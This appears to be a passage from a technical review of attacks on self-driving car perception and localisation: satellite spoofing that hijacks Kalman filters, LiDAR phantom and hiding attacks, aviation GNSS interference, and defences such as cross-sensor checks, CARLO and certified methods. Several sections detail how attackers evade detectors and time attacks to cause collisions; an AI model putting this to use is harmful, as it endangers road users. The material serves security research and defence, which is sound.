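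Random position errors of about 10 centimetres caused most of the drop in PointRCNN's score, and optimising them lowered it by only another 5 points. The detector seems to have been vulnerable to distorted scans in general, so training on such scans might help.

Li and colleagues edited the trajectory directly instead of sending false satellite signals, and treated each scan as lasting half a second because the labelled scans were that far apart. A real scan lasts 50 milliseconds, and over that time the inertial sensors would normally supply most of the movement estimate. If false satellite positions made the estimate drift by 10 centimetres per second, the error would grow by only 5 millimetres during one scan. A sudden jump would distort the scan more, but the software would be more likely to reject it. The study shows that the detectors depend on an accurate trajectory, but not that an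 attacker could falsify it enough through satellite signals.

### How false positions take over

Self-driving cars with detailed maps stay in their lane by comparing their position with the map, so they need to know that position to within centimetres. They usually estimate it by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors and LiDAR scans matched to the map. These sources rely on very different physics, but Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that false satellite positions alone can mislead the combined estimate.

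The weakness lies in the Kalman filter, a method that weights each source by its stated uncertainty. Of 18 recent papers on fused vehicle positioning that the team surveyed, 14 used one. In one dimension, let *x* be the filter's estimate of how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and *P* the variance of that estimate (the square of its typical error). When a sensor reports a position *z* with variance *R*, the filter calculates

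*K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), new *x* = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), new *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*.

The weight *K* is close to 0 when the filter's own estimate is much more precise than the reading, and close to 1 when it is much less precise. A common safeguard rejects the reading as an outlier if

(*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*) > 3.84.

Suppose the car is in the centre of its lane and the filter's estimate is correct, so *x* = 0. An attacker sends a satellite position 40 centimetres to the right, with a stated typical error of 20 centimetres.

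| | Precise estimate | Uncertain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the filter's estimate | 5 cm | 40 cm |
| Weight of the satellite reading (*K*) | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Shift caused by the false reading | 2.4 cm | 32 cm |
| Largest false reading the filter accepts | 40 cm | 88 cm |

The same false reading moves the uncertain estimate 32 centimetres, more than ten times as far. The LiDAR can then correct this error if its own position estimate is precise. If its typical error is 5 centimetres, its next correct reading reduces the 32 centimetres to about 2. But if its typical error is also 40 centimetres at that moment, 27 centimetres remain.

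Each update also lowers *P*, so the filter treats its false estimate as increasingly precise. Suppose further false readings push the estimate 90 centimetres from the true position, while the filter's calculated typical error falls to 18 centimetres. The LiDAR now recovers and reports the correct position with a typical error of 5 centimetres. The outlier test gives 0.9²/(0.18² + 0.05²), or about 23, so the filter rejects the correct reading. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. Once it begins, the false positions can move the estimate with almost no correction from the LiDAR.

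The team tested the filter in Apollo, whose developers report an average accuracy of 5.4 centimetres. The team first searched for the most damaging false positions over periods of 10 seconds. In one real recording, 71 per cent of these attacks shifted the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, and 14 per cent shifted it by more than 2 metres. In simulated data without sensor noise, no attack shifted it by more than 8 centimetres. Fusion therefore protected the car most of the time, and the large errors occurred mainly when the filter's estimate and the LiDAR's position were both uncertain.

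An attacker following the car cannot observe those uncertainties, but can watch how the car moves. The attacker therefore begins by introducing a small, constant position error. If the filter's estimate shifts to the right, the car steers left towards where it calculates the centre of the lane to be. A noticeable drift suggests that the filter is in a weak period, and the attacker then increases the error rapidly.

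On an ordinary road, the car leaves the pavement after a shift of about 0.9 metres and enters the opposite lane after about 2.4 metres.

Success within two minutes, in per cent:

| Method | Leaves the road | Enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, best settings for each of six recordings | At least 97 | At least 91 |
| Full attack, settings chosen on other recordings | 84 | 81 |
| Constant error only, one recording | 14 | 7 |
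| Random false positions, one recording | 4 | 0.2 |

The second row is a better guide to what a real attacker could achieve, because the first assumes that the attacker already knows which settings will work best on that drive. Successful attacks with the best settings took about half a minute on average. For five of the six recordings, the team had no suitable LiDAR map, so it assumed perfect LiDAR positions. That assumption should have made the attack harder.

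In a simulator, the full Apollo system drove into a road barrier and a stop sign. Its obstacle detector was running, but Apollo relies on its positioning software to detect when the car is leaving its lane. The team did not test the attack on a real car, and the attacker must be able to follow the victim and track its position very precisely. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available to the team, so the results do not show how other companies' systems would respond.

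A sensor whose data the filter does not use can help, because a false position in the filter does not alter that sensor's reading. Apollo's filter did not use camera measurements of the car's distance from the lane markings. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used these measurements as a separate check and detected every attack in their recorded drives without a false alarm. The check needs visible markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on stretches of road without them. If the filter had used the markings, attacks might have succeeded mainly where the markings were hard to detect, and the check would have been less useful.

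### False positions in aircraft

A shared satellite input has affected airliners in normal service. A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and expected path with a stored map of the ground, and warns the pilots to pull up if a collision seems likely. Although it is not a learned classifier, it also uses sensor readings to assess danger, and a false position can make that assessment wrong.

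The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) describes false "PULL UP" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led to steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over alerts about other aircraft, so a false one could distract a crew from a nearby aircraft.

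The same interference can affect clocks, fuel calculations, the flight management system and the position an aircraft broadcasts. Some errors appear only after the aircraft has left the affected area. The previous edition of the bulletin, from 2024, listed a deviation in the combined inertial and satellite position among the symptoms, so combining the two sources did not always keep the false data out.

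Many aircraft systems take both position and time from satellites, according to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) from EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management. The backups can depend on satellites too. In very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that check the calibration of ground-based navigation beacons that aircraft use when satellite positioning fails. The plan followed a June 2025 request for immediate action from ministers of 13 European countries. It relies on operating procedures at first, because no technical solution can be fitted to every type of aircraft in the short term.

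The bulletin describes a pattern across many flights but does not count the incidents. It treats jamming and spoofing as suspected causes because no cockpit alert distinguishes between them. EASA did not classify the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory measures, but it recommends that backups for failed equipment should not rely on satellite signals. It also advises crews to compare satellite time with another time source, and manufacturers to assess what happens when several systems receive false data at once.

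### What independence requires

Two sensors protect against an attack independently only if no single action can falsify both. A designer can check this by tracing everything each sensor's data depends on, then falsifying or disconnecting each shared input in a test to see which outputs change. Some shared parts matter more for accidental failures than for attacks. For example, a remote attacker may be unable to reach a shared power supply, but a loose connector there can still disable every sensor that depends on it.

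| What sensors may share | Question to ask | How one problem can affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Can one signal, object or kind of weather disturb both? | A mirror deflects the pulses of every LiDAR that points at it |
| Power | Do both use the same supply or fuse? | A voltage drop switches off the camera and the radar together |
| Clock | Does the same source set the time for both? | At 20 m/s, a timing error of 50 milliseconds misplaces the surroundings by a metre |
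| Calibration | Does the software correct both with the same position or alignment data? | A false trajectory distorts the scans of all the LiDARs |
| Software | Does one program merge the data or decide which readings to reject? | A false satellite position makes the filter discard a correct LiDAR position |
| Training data | Did both detectors learn from the same recordings? | Both miss a kind of hazard that was rare in those recordings |

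## Detecting false data by cross-checking sensors

An attacker who falsifies a reading has to keep it consistent with everything else the vehicle measures. This is difficult, and many defences look for the contradictions that remain. For example, laser pulses may seem to pass through a false car, or the radar may detect nothing where the LiDAR detects an obstacle.

### Physical checks within one sensor

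The 2019 attack on Apollo faked a nearby car with only about 60 LiDAR points. Sun, Cao and colleagues investigated why a detector accepts so few points as a car in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). A real car can return few points if it is far away or mostly hidden behind something. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors had learned to recognise such cars without checking whether distance or an obstruction explained the missing points.

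To test this, they took the LiDAR points of 200 cars from KITTI, 100 partly hidden and 100 more than 30 metres away, and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead of the sensor. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected all of the moved cars, with almost the same confidence as before. An attacker can therefore fake a car by copying the points of a partly hidden one, without knowing anything about the detector. This black-box attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on average.

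Their defence, CARLO, checks whether a detected car blocks light as a solid object would. Every laser pulse shows that the space between the sensor and the point it hits is empty. CARLO divides the detector's box around the car into cells 25 centimetres wide, about 700 for an ordinary car, and calculates

*f* = (cells known to be empty) / (all cells in the box).

A real car stops the pulses at its near surface, so the sensor gets little data about the cells behind that surface and *f* is low. If there are only 60 false points, most pulses pass through the box and hit the road or a wall behind it. These pulses show that most of the cells are empty, so *f* is high. The values for real and false cars did not overlap in the team's data, but the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car.

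CARLO therefore begins with a faster test that needs about 5 milliseconds. It counts the points in the frustum that contains the box, and calculates

*g* = (points behind the box) / (all points in the frustum).

Suppose the frustum contains 400 points. If 20 of them lie behind the box, *g* is 0.05 and the car is probably real. If 300 lie behind it, *g* is 0.75 and the car is probably false. Points from the ground make some cases hard to distinguish, so CARLO uses *g* alone for the clear cases and calculates *f* only for the rest. Together, the two steps take an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

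CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. With 200 false points, the most the team's equipment could place reliably, the rate fell from more than 95 per cent to below 9.5 per cent. At most 0.5 per cent of the objects CARLO rejected were real cars, and those cars were all at least 40 metres away.

Sun and colleagues also redesigned the detector. Their version, sequential view fusion (SVF), first arranges the points as they appear from the sensor, where a hidden car lies beside the object that hides it. One network scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and a second uses the points and their scores to detect objects. This lowered the mean attack success rate to 2.3 per cent, but reduced the detectors' average precision by 0.6 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the scene.

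Two simpler remedies were much less effective. Existing detectors that combine the sensor's view with a view from above were as vulnerable as ordinary ones, because they relied mainly on the view from above. Retraining on false cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 84 to 70 per cent for PointPillars and from 88 to 80 per cent for PointRCNN. It also reduced both models' precision on the most difficult real cars by more than 10 points.

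Sun and colleagues tested both defences against adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, the attacker searched for false points that would make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the first network's scores. Both attacks failed, but the attacker could only move and rotate the false points as a group. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee and that stronger attacks might succeed. They estimated that no detector could tell that a car drawn with about 1,500 well-placed points was false.

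Later attacks exceeded those limits. Newer equipment can fake a whole car's points on the VLP-16, and the frustum attack usually evades CARLO by placing its false points behind a real car. The 5.5 per cent figure is therefore an older result for one kind of phantom. CARLO may still help on LiDARs with timing randomisation, which makes a complete car hard to fake, but only against crude phantoms.

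It also offers no protection against hiding attacks, because it examines only the objects that the detector has already reported.

### Recovering a vehicle that the detector missed

When an adversarial object hides a car from a LiDAR detector, the scan usually still contains laser points reflected from the car, but they are mixed with points from the object, and the detector fails to recognise the mixture. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the car's points to recover it.

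Their software removes the road surface from the scan and groups the remaining points ahead of the vehicle into clusters. If the cluster that most resembles a vehicle has no matching detection, the software treats it as suspicious. A neural network then estimates where the surface of a vehicle would lie within the cluster. The software deletes every point too far from this surface and passes the cleaned scan back to the detector. The network learns the shapes of vehicles, which vary much less than the shapes of the objects an attacker might choose.

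The distance threshold for deleting a point must be low enough to remove the adversarial object without being so low that it deletes parts of the real car. The team optimised the threshold together with the network, and both lower and higher values recovered fewer vehicles.

They tested four attacks on PIXOR, a LiDAR detector, using KITTI scenes with the target 10 to 50 metres away. For each attack and each 10-metre distance range, they selected 60 scans in which the attack had succeeded. The table compares their method with an earlier defence that searches by trial and error for the points to remove.

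Share of hidden vehicles recovered, in per cent (lowest and highest result across the four distance ranges):

| How the attacker hides the vehicle | New defence | Earlier search-based defence |
|---|---|---|
| Specially shaped object on the roof | 88–93 | 77–88 |
| Improved shape, designed for real scanning conditions | 90–95 | 80–83 |
| Ordinary objects at chosen places around the vehicle | 90–93 | 80–87 |
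| Ordinary object that triggers a backdoor planted in training | 88–93 | 75–82 |

The gain in speed matters more. The new method and the detector together took less than 0.06 seconds per scan, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 seconds for the search. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in 0.06 seconds but 29 to 44 metres during the search. A third method, which looks for the shadows of hidden obstacles, found 83 per cent of them but needed more than 17 seconds. On a smaller computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, the new defence took 0.12 seconds per scan with PIXOR and 0.09 with PointPillars. The PIXOR version is slightly too slow for a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second.

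When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the network on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, it still recovered 87 to 92 per cent of the vehicles. When they trained it on random clusters of points instead of any known attack, it recovered 72 to 90 per cent, with the weakest results at long range. With a real LiDAR-equipped vehicle, the method recovered 87 to 93 per cent of hidden sedans in three parked scenes. It recovered only 80 per cent of hidden vans, even though the team had added vans to the training data.

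In a simulator, the defence wrongly detected roadside objects as vehicles in 0 to 2.1 per cent of scans, most often with bus shelters. At ten scans a second, a rate of 2.1 per cent would produce a false detection about every five seconds while a shelter is in view. A tracker would probably discard an isolated false detection.

The team did not test the method against an attacker who adapts to it. The method assumes that the adversarial object lies outside the vehicle's surface, so an attacker might press it flat against the bodywork, where its points would be too close to delete. Objects that make the cluster look less like a vehicle might prevent the software from examining it. The method also needs points from the hidden car, so it could not recover a vehicle that a laser attack had erased from the scan.

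### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can provide evidence lost from the first sensor's data. The software uses an object reported by sensor A to predict what sensor B should measure, and raises an alarm if B's actual reading differs too much from the prediction.

Suppose the LiDAR reports a car at distance *d*ₗ and the radar reports it at *d*ᵣ. If their typical errors are σₗ and σᵣ and both sensors are working normally, the typical difference between them is

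σ = √(σₗ² + σᵣ²).

With errors of 0.1 metres for the LiDAR and 0.5 for the radar, σ is about 0.51 metres. The designer chooses *k*, and the alarm goes off when |*d*ₗ − *d*ᵣ| exceeds *k*σ. A low *k* catches small falsifications but also lets ordinary noise trigger false alarms.

The next table assumes normally distributed errors, ten independent comparisons a second, and an attacker who shifts the LiDAR's distance by 1.5 metres:

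| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Share of comparisons that miss the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ (1.0 metre) | 2.2 seconds | 17 per cent |
| 3σ (1.5 metres) | 37 seconds | 52 per cent |
| 4σ (2.0 metres) | 26 minutes | 86 per cent |

None of the three thresholds in the table works well for a single comparison. But the 7-metre shift in the frustum attack would exceed all of them, so a radar measuring the same car could expose the attack. On a busy road, though, the radar may receive several echoes from nearly the same direction.

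Comparing readings over time improves the trade-off, because an attack lasts longer than a burst of noise. One common method keeps a running total,

*S* = max(0, *S*ₚ + |*d*ₗ − *d*ᵣ| − *b*),

where *S*ₚ is the previous total and *b* is an allowance for normal disagreement. In the example, ordinary differences average about 0.4 metres, so with *b* set to 0.6 the total usually stays close to zero. A lasting shift of 1.5 metres adds about 0.9 at each step, and an alarm threshold of 3 is crossed on the fourth comparison, after less than half a second.

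An adaptive attacker who knows *b* can avoid the alarm indefinitely by keeping the average difference below 0.6 metres. The check still limits the error this attacker can cause, which is useful if an error of half a metre is harmless, but that may not be true for a car's position in its lane. An attacker could also falsify data only briefly, so that the total falls back before it reaches the threshold.

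Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain in their survey that such checks often work because many attacks cannot place an error precisely or sustain it from frame to frame. The false data then conflicts with nearby objects, earlier measurements or plausible motion. Checks on camera data, for instance, look for objects that appear and disappear abruptly or do not fit their surroundings. The checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare. But attackers have begun to adapt. SLAP, an attack described in the survey, projects a deceptive pattern in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors.

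A missing detection is harder to interpret than a wrong distance. If the LiDAR detects a pedestrian and the camera does not, the software must determine whether the camera should have detected one. A miss is strong evidence of a fault or an attack in good light at 15 metres, but weak evidence at night or when a parked van blocks the camera's view. A check that ignores visibility will either raise constant false alarms or need such a high threshold that it misses attacks. The data-asymmetry monitor accounts for each sensor's usual detection rate, but a single average rate cannot reflect these differences between scenes.

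The comparison also shows that two readings disagree, but not which one is false. To identify the false one, the software needs a third source, a reliable earlier measurement, or knowledge of which sensor is easier to falsify. Marzullo's fusion, for example, needs a majority of correct sensors.

### Training a network to ignore one source

A designer can also train a network to recognize suspicious disagreements between sensors. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang and colleagues train a fusion network to compare the features from all its sources, identify a source that does not match the others, and exclude its information from the final decision. Unlike an ordinary early-fusion network, this one is supposed to ignore false features however extreme they are.

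With a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, false camera features would conflict with matching data from the other two sensors. With only two sensors, the network would have no basis for choosing which one to exclude. The method also assumes that the attacker falsifies only one source. If an adversarial object misled both the camera and the LiDAR, the correct radar data could look like the exception, and the network might exclude the only sensor that still detects the hazard.

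The defence is also a learned model, so an attacker can search for inputs that cause errors in both the detector and the sensor comparison. A defence that performs well against the attacks used in testing may still fail against a stronger attack.

### What certified methods prove

Certified robustness replaces such tests with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, even an adaptive one, can change the output. *MMCert* (2024) presents such a method for models with several inputs. The method draws random samples from each input separately, runs a base model on each combined sample, and takes a vote among the predictions. A small alteration can change the outcome only if it appears in enough of the samples.

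The following is a simplified version of the argument. Let modality *m* contain *nₘ* elements, such as pixels or LiDAR points. The method samples *kₘ* of them, and the attacker can alter at most *rₘ*. The probability that a sample contains no altered element from any modality is

*q* = ∏ₘ C(*nₘ* − *rₘ*, *kₘ*) / C(*nₘ*, *kₘ*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* elements from *n*. The attacker can change at most a share 1 − *q* of the votes. If the leading answer has a share *p*₁ of the votes and the next one *p*₂, the result is safe whenever

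*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2(1 − *q*).

The factor of two is there because every vote that changes sides takes one from the leader and gives one to its rival.

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the scan 10,000 points, and each sample contains 100 of each. If the attacker alters ten pixels and ten points, about 82 per cent of the samples contain no altered data. The attack can change at most 18 per cent of the votes, so a result of 75 to 25 for "danger" could fall to 57 to 43, which is still "danger". If the attacker alters 20 of each, the attack can change up to 33 per cent of the votes. The result could then fall to 42 to 58, so the guarantee no longer holds.

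Sampling each modality separately lets the designer decide how much of each to keep. If an image has 100,000 pixels and a LiDAR scan has 10,000 points, a sample of 200 elements drawn from both together would contain only about 18 LiDAR points on average. This may be one reason why *MMCert* reports much better results than randomized ablation, an earlier certified method for a single input. The comparison covered finding the road in sensor data and recognising emotions, but not detecting pedestrians.

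The guarantee reduces accuracy because the base model receives so little of the scene at once. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a printed patch one metre square and 10 metres away covers about 10,000 pixels, or 1 per cent of a million-pixel image. With 100 pixels per sample, 63 per cent of the samples would include part of the patch, too many to certify any result. With 20 pixels, only 18 per cent would, but a model can recognise very little from so few. The voting also multiplies the computation. If one prediction takes 5 milliseconds, 100 take half a second unless the computer runs them in parallel.

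*COMMIT* (2024) certifies camera-and-LiDAR fusion against semantic transformations, which change the scene in a meaningful way, such as by rotating the car ahead, instead of altering a few pixels or points. For a rotation, the attack limit is a range of angles, and the proof has to cover all of them, including those nobody tested. One way is to divide the range into small steps and prove that the sensor data cannot change enough between one step and the next to alter the result.

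The evaluation found that current fusion models were more robust than single-sensor models, and that the fusion design made an important difference. But it covered rotated cars, which both sensors record accurately, so it does not show how fusion models perform when a LiDAR reports false distances while the camera works normally. A certificate of robustness to rotation also does not cover stickers on the car.

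### Comparing scans from several vehicles

Another vehicle can provide a view that the attacker has not falsified. A laser aimed at one car rarely reaches a second car's LiDAR at the right angle and time, so a false obstacle should be missing from the second car's scan. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to check the victim's scan.

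The victim's software takes its own LiDAR scan and its neighbours' scans, and marks in each the ground that an obstacle covers and the area behind it that the LiDAR cannot see. It then treats ground as unsafe only if it is marked in both the victim's scan and the neighbours' scans. If the victim's LiDAR reports a false obstacle 8 metres ahead and a neighbour has a clear view of an empty road there, the software removes the obstacle. If false points hide a real pedestrian behind them, the software still treats the pedestrian's position as unsafe, because it lies in the victim's unseen area and is also marked in the neighbour's scan.

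The paper proves that, under false-obstacle attacks, removal attacks and adversarial objects, this shared area contains every real obstacle within view of both vehicles. The proof assumes at most one attack and excludes attacks on the vehicles' positions. It also models a removal attack as false points that stay in the scan, whereas the physical version leaves a gap. Because the victim would have no marked area in that gap, the comparison would seem to discard the pedestrian even though the neighbour reported one. Treating an unexplained gap as unseen ground might solve this.

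In a simulator, the software correctly identified one scene without an attack, one false obstacle and two removal attacks. The two vehicles were 20 metres apart, with a pedestrian between them in three of the scenes. These four demonstrations do not establish a success rate, and none included a neighbouring vehicle that deliberately sent false data.

The method depends heavily on trust between vehicles. If a neighbour reports an empty road where a pedestrian is standing, the software discards the pedestrian. Accepting obstacles from either scan would prevent this, but a dishonest neighbour could stop the car by inventing an obstacle. Digital signatures can prove which vehicle sent a scan, but not that the scan is true, and an honest vehicle may itself be under attack. A third vehicle could settle some disputes, if one is nearby with a clear view. Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise conclude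 that sharing data between vehicles is only as good as the communication and the assumptions about trust.

### What to do when sensors disagree

After detecting a contradiction between sensors, the vehicle must still decide how to respond. As with the voting rules, ignoring an obstacle that only one sensor reports makes hiding attacks easier, and braking for it makes phantom attacks easier.

Let *p* be the probability that the disputed obstacle is real, *C* the harm of hitting it and *B* the harm of an unnecessary emergency stop. Braking causes less expected harm when

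*p* > *B*/(*B* + *C*).

If a collision is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 per cent. That threshold is so low that almost any disagreement seems to justify braking. However, an attacker can produce disagreements at will, so a rate measured in ordinary driving no longer gives the right *p*. The harm of each stop also depends on the traffic, since hard braking may be nearly harmless on an empty street but dangerous in front of a lorry.

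A rule that always stops the car when a check fails makes the attack easier, because the attacker no longer needs a phantom that passes the checks. Sun and colleagues recommend emergency braking when false points are too realistic for the detector to recognise. This is reasonable for avoiding a collision, but it lets a capable attacker stop the car whenever their laser reaches it. Sometimes the attacker does not need false data. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes work by Wan and colleagues, who found places beside a car's route where an ordinary object made the planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily.

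Slowing gently before braking hard gives the car more time to resolve a conflict between its sensors. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h receives conflicting reports about an object 50 metres ahead. Slowing to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres. In that time, the car can compare its sensors' readings about 28 more times as it approaches. It is then 19 metres from the object and needs only about 5 metres to stop at 7 m/s². If the object is false, the attacker has caused a short delay instead of an emergency stop.

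This works only if the disagreement begins early enough. If it begins at 15 metres, the car in the example, which needs 14 metres to stop, must brake at once or risk a collision. The response can also depend on whether data is missing or contradicted. A sudden gap in a LiDAR scan could hide an obstacle, so the car can slow down as it would before a blind corner. An apparent car that the radar, the camera and earlier scans all contradict justifies a much weaker reaction.

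## From a missed detection to a collision

A car that detects a conflict between its sensors can slow down. If it detects no conflict, its safety depends on how long the attack lasts. With a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, the detector has a new chance to find a hidden pedestrian in each scan, so one miss usually makes no difference. To cause a collision, a hiding attack has to keep working until the car can no longer stop in time.

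### How long a hazard must stay hidden

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) takes half a second to react to a detection and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 ≈ 26 metres.

If a pedestrian standing in the lane comes into view at 60 metres, the car travels about 34 metres before it reaches the last point where detecting the pedestrian would still prevent the collision. That takes 2.25 seconds, enough time for 22 full scans.

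If the attack hides the pedestrian in 90 per cent of scans, and the scans are independent, it succeeds in all 22 about 10 per cent of the time (0.9²²). That rises to about 80 per cent if the attack works in 99 per cent of scans, and the attacker needs about 97 per cent per scan for an even chance. A late detection still reduces the harm. If the detector finds the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last safe moment, the car hits them at about 30 km/h instead of 54.

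Real scans are correlated, because the view changes little in a tenth of a second. A pattern that deceives the detector in one scan will probably deceive it in the next, and a laser that has lost its target will probably miss again. Suppose the attack hides the pedestrian in every scan on nine approaches out of ten, and in no scan on the tenth. The rate per scan is still 90 per cent, but the pedestrian stays hidden throughout 90 per cent of approaches instead of 10 per cent. Failures can also cluster at one distance. If the attack always fails for two scans when the car is about 35 metres away, and succeeds in all the others, the rate per scan is 91 per cent, yet the car detects the pedestrian in time on every approach. The average rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a collision.

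Tracking also affects the attacker's chances. Detectors produce stray detections, so a tracker may wait to accept a new object until the detector has found it in several scans. The next table gives the attacker's chances against three invented trackers, again assuming independent scans.

Chance that the tracker never accepts the pedestrian during the 22 scans, in per cent:

| Detections in a row that the tracker requires | Hidden in 70% of scans | Hidden in 90% of scans | Hidden in 99% of scans |
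|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.04 | 10 | 80 |
| Two | 20 | 82 | 99.8 |
| Three | 66 | 98 | Over 99.9 |

Requiring three detections in a row filters out brief false detections, but it also lets an attack that fails in 30% of scans hide the pedestrian on two-thirds of approaches.

The attack is harder if the tracker accepted the pedestrian before it began. The tracker keeps estimating the pedestrian's position through missed scans, and an occasional detection can renew the track. The attacker must then hide the pedestrian without a break until the tracker drops the track, so the attacker does better to start before the pedestrian comes into view.

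### Tracing the error through the software

In their 2025 survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues analyse attacks with a diagram they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to reach the next node. The errors also have attributes, and three of them matter most for a hiding attack:

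- *Precision* is how accurately the attacker controls the error.
- *Continuity* is whether the error lasts for a single frame, for several frames with gaps, or for every frame.
- *Distance* is how close the error's effect is to the victim's vehicle.

The next table follows an attack that removes an obstacle's LiDAR points.

| Stage | What must hold for the attack to continue | What could stop it |
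|---|---|---|
| LiDAR detector | It misses the obstacle in nearly every frame | The laser loses its target |
| Fusion | The LiDAR dominates the combined result | The camera or radar can report the obstacle alone |
| Tracking | The misses continue without long gaps | An existing track survives the gaps |
| Planning | The missing obstacle is close to the car's path | The car was going to stop or turn anyway |
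| Collision | The car is moving and too close to stop | The detector recovers in time |

Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or localisation under sensor fusion, so many of the others might fail at the second stage.

An object is harder to hide at close range because it returns more laser points and fills more of the camera image. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack using ordinary physical objects that worked at distances down to 5 metres but became less effective as the target got closer. An attacker may not need to succeed that close, because in the example above the collision is unavoidable if the pedestrian stays hidden until the car is 26 metres away.

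The graph contains no probabilities, so it shows where an attack may fail but not how often. One of its rules limits an attack to medium continuity if it succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames. An attack that succeeds in exactly 90 per cent could therefore receive the highest rating, yet it would fail on nine approaches out of ten if frames were independent and the tracker needed only one detection. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. On every measure, at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

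Real driving software also contains safeguards that laboratory versions leave out. Apollo, for instance, predicts other vehicles' paths with a neural network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It smooths each object's past movement first, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack makes a parked car appear to be about to pull out, but Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car. An experiment that connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without these safeguards can therefore exaggerate the danger.

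An attacker can also exploit how the software tracks objects. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a recorded scene from nuScenes by making a nearby car's label switch to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the original track after half a second. The new track was too short for the software to predict a path, so it had no prediction for the real car. The Uber test car in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her class. Changing a label requires less precise and less continuous interference than hiding an object completely, but the result depends on how the tracker handles changes of class.

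In a second test, Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second. BEVFusion, the camera-and-LiDAR detector, then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead because the two sensors' data no longer matched. Earlier studies had found that attacks could delay detection by more than 8 seconds in some cases. Zhang and colleagues inserted the wrong labels and the delay directly into the data, so their tests show how the software reacts to these errors but not whether an attacker could cause them on the road.

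A car may also keep an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into cells and marks each one as free or occupied without having to recognise what is there. In principle, the grid could stop the car from driving into an object that the detector has missed, but it usually relies on the same sensors as the detector. The mirror attacks by Yahia and colleagues corrupted both Autoware's occupancy grid and its object detection.

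### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier physical tests of LiDAR spoofing against an approaching vehicle had reached only 5 km/h, with the attacking device at most 10 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with the device up to 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. A roadside device aimed itself at the LiDAR and tried to hide the pedestrian. The team recorded four runs at each speed.

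The researchers used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation. They used an adapted version against the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. This version concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target. Each LiDAR had its own learned detector.

Share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian, in per cent:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
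|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

The team gives the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres. A half-second reaction time adds about 8 metres, so the car would have to detect the pedestrian from at least 28 metres away. On the Livox, the detector never found the pedestrian between 70 and 30 metres, and it found them in only 4 per cent of scans between 30 and 20 metres. That 4 per cent would be a single detection, because the car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds and four runs at ten scans a second would produce only about 24 scans. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. Between 20 and 10 metres, it hid the pedestrian in 83 per cent of scans at 10 km/h and 85 per cent at 60 km/h.

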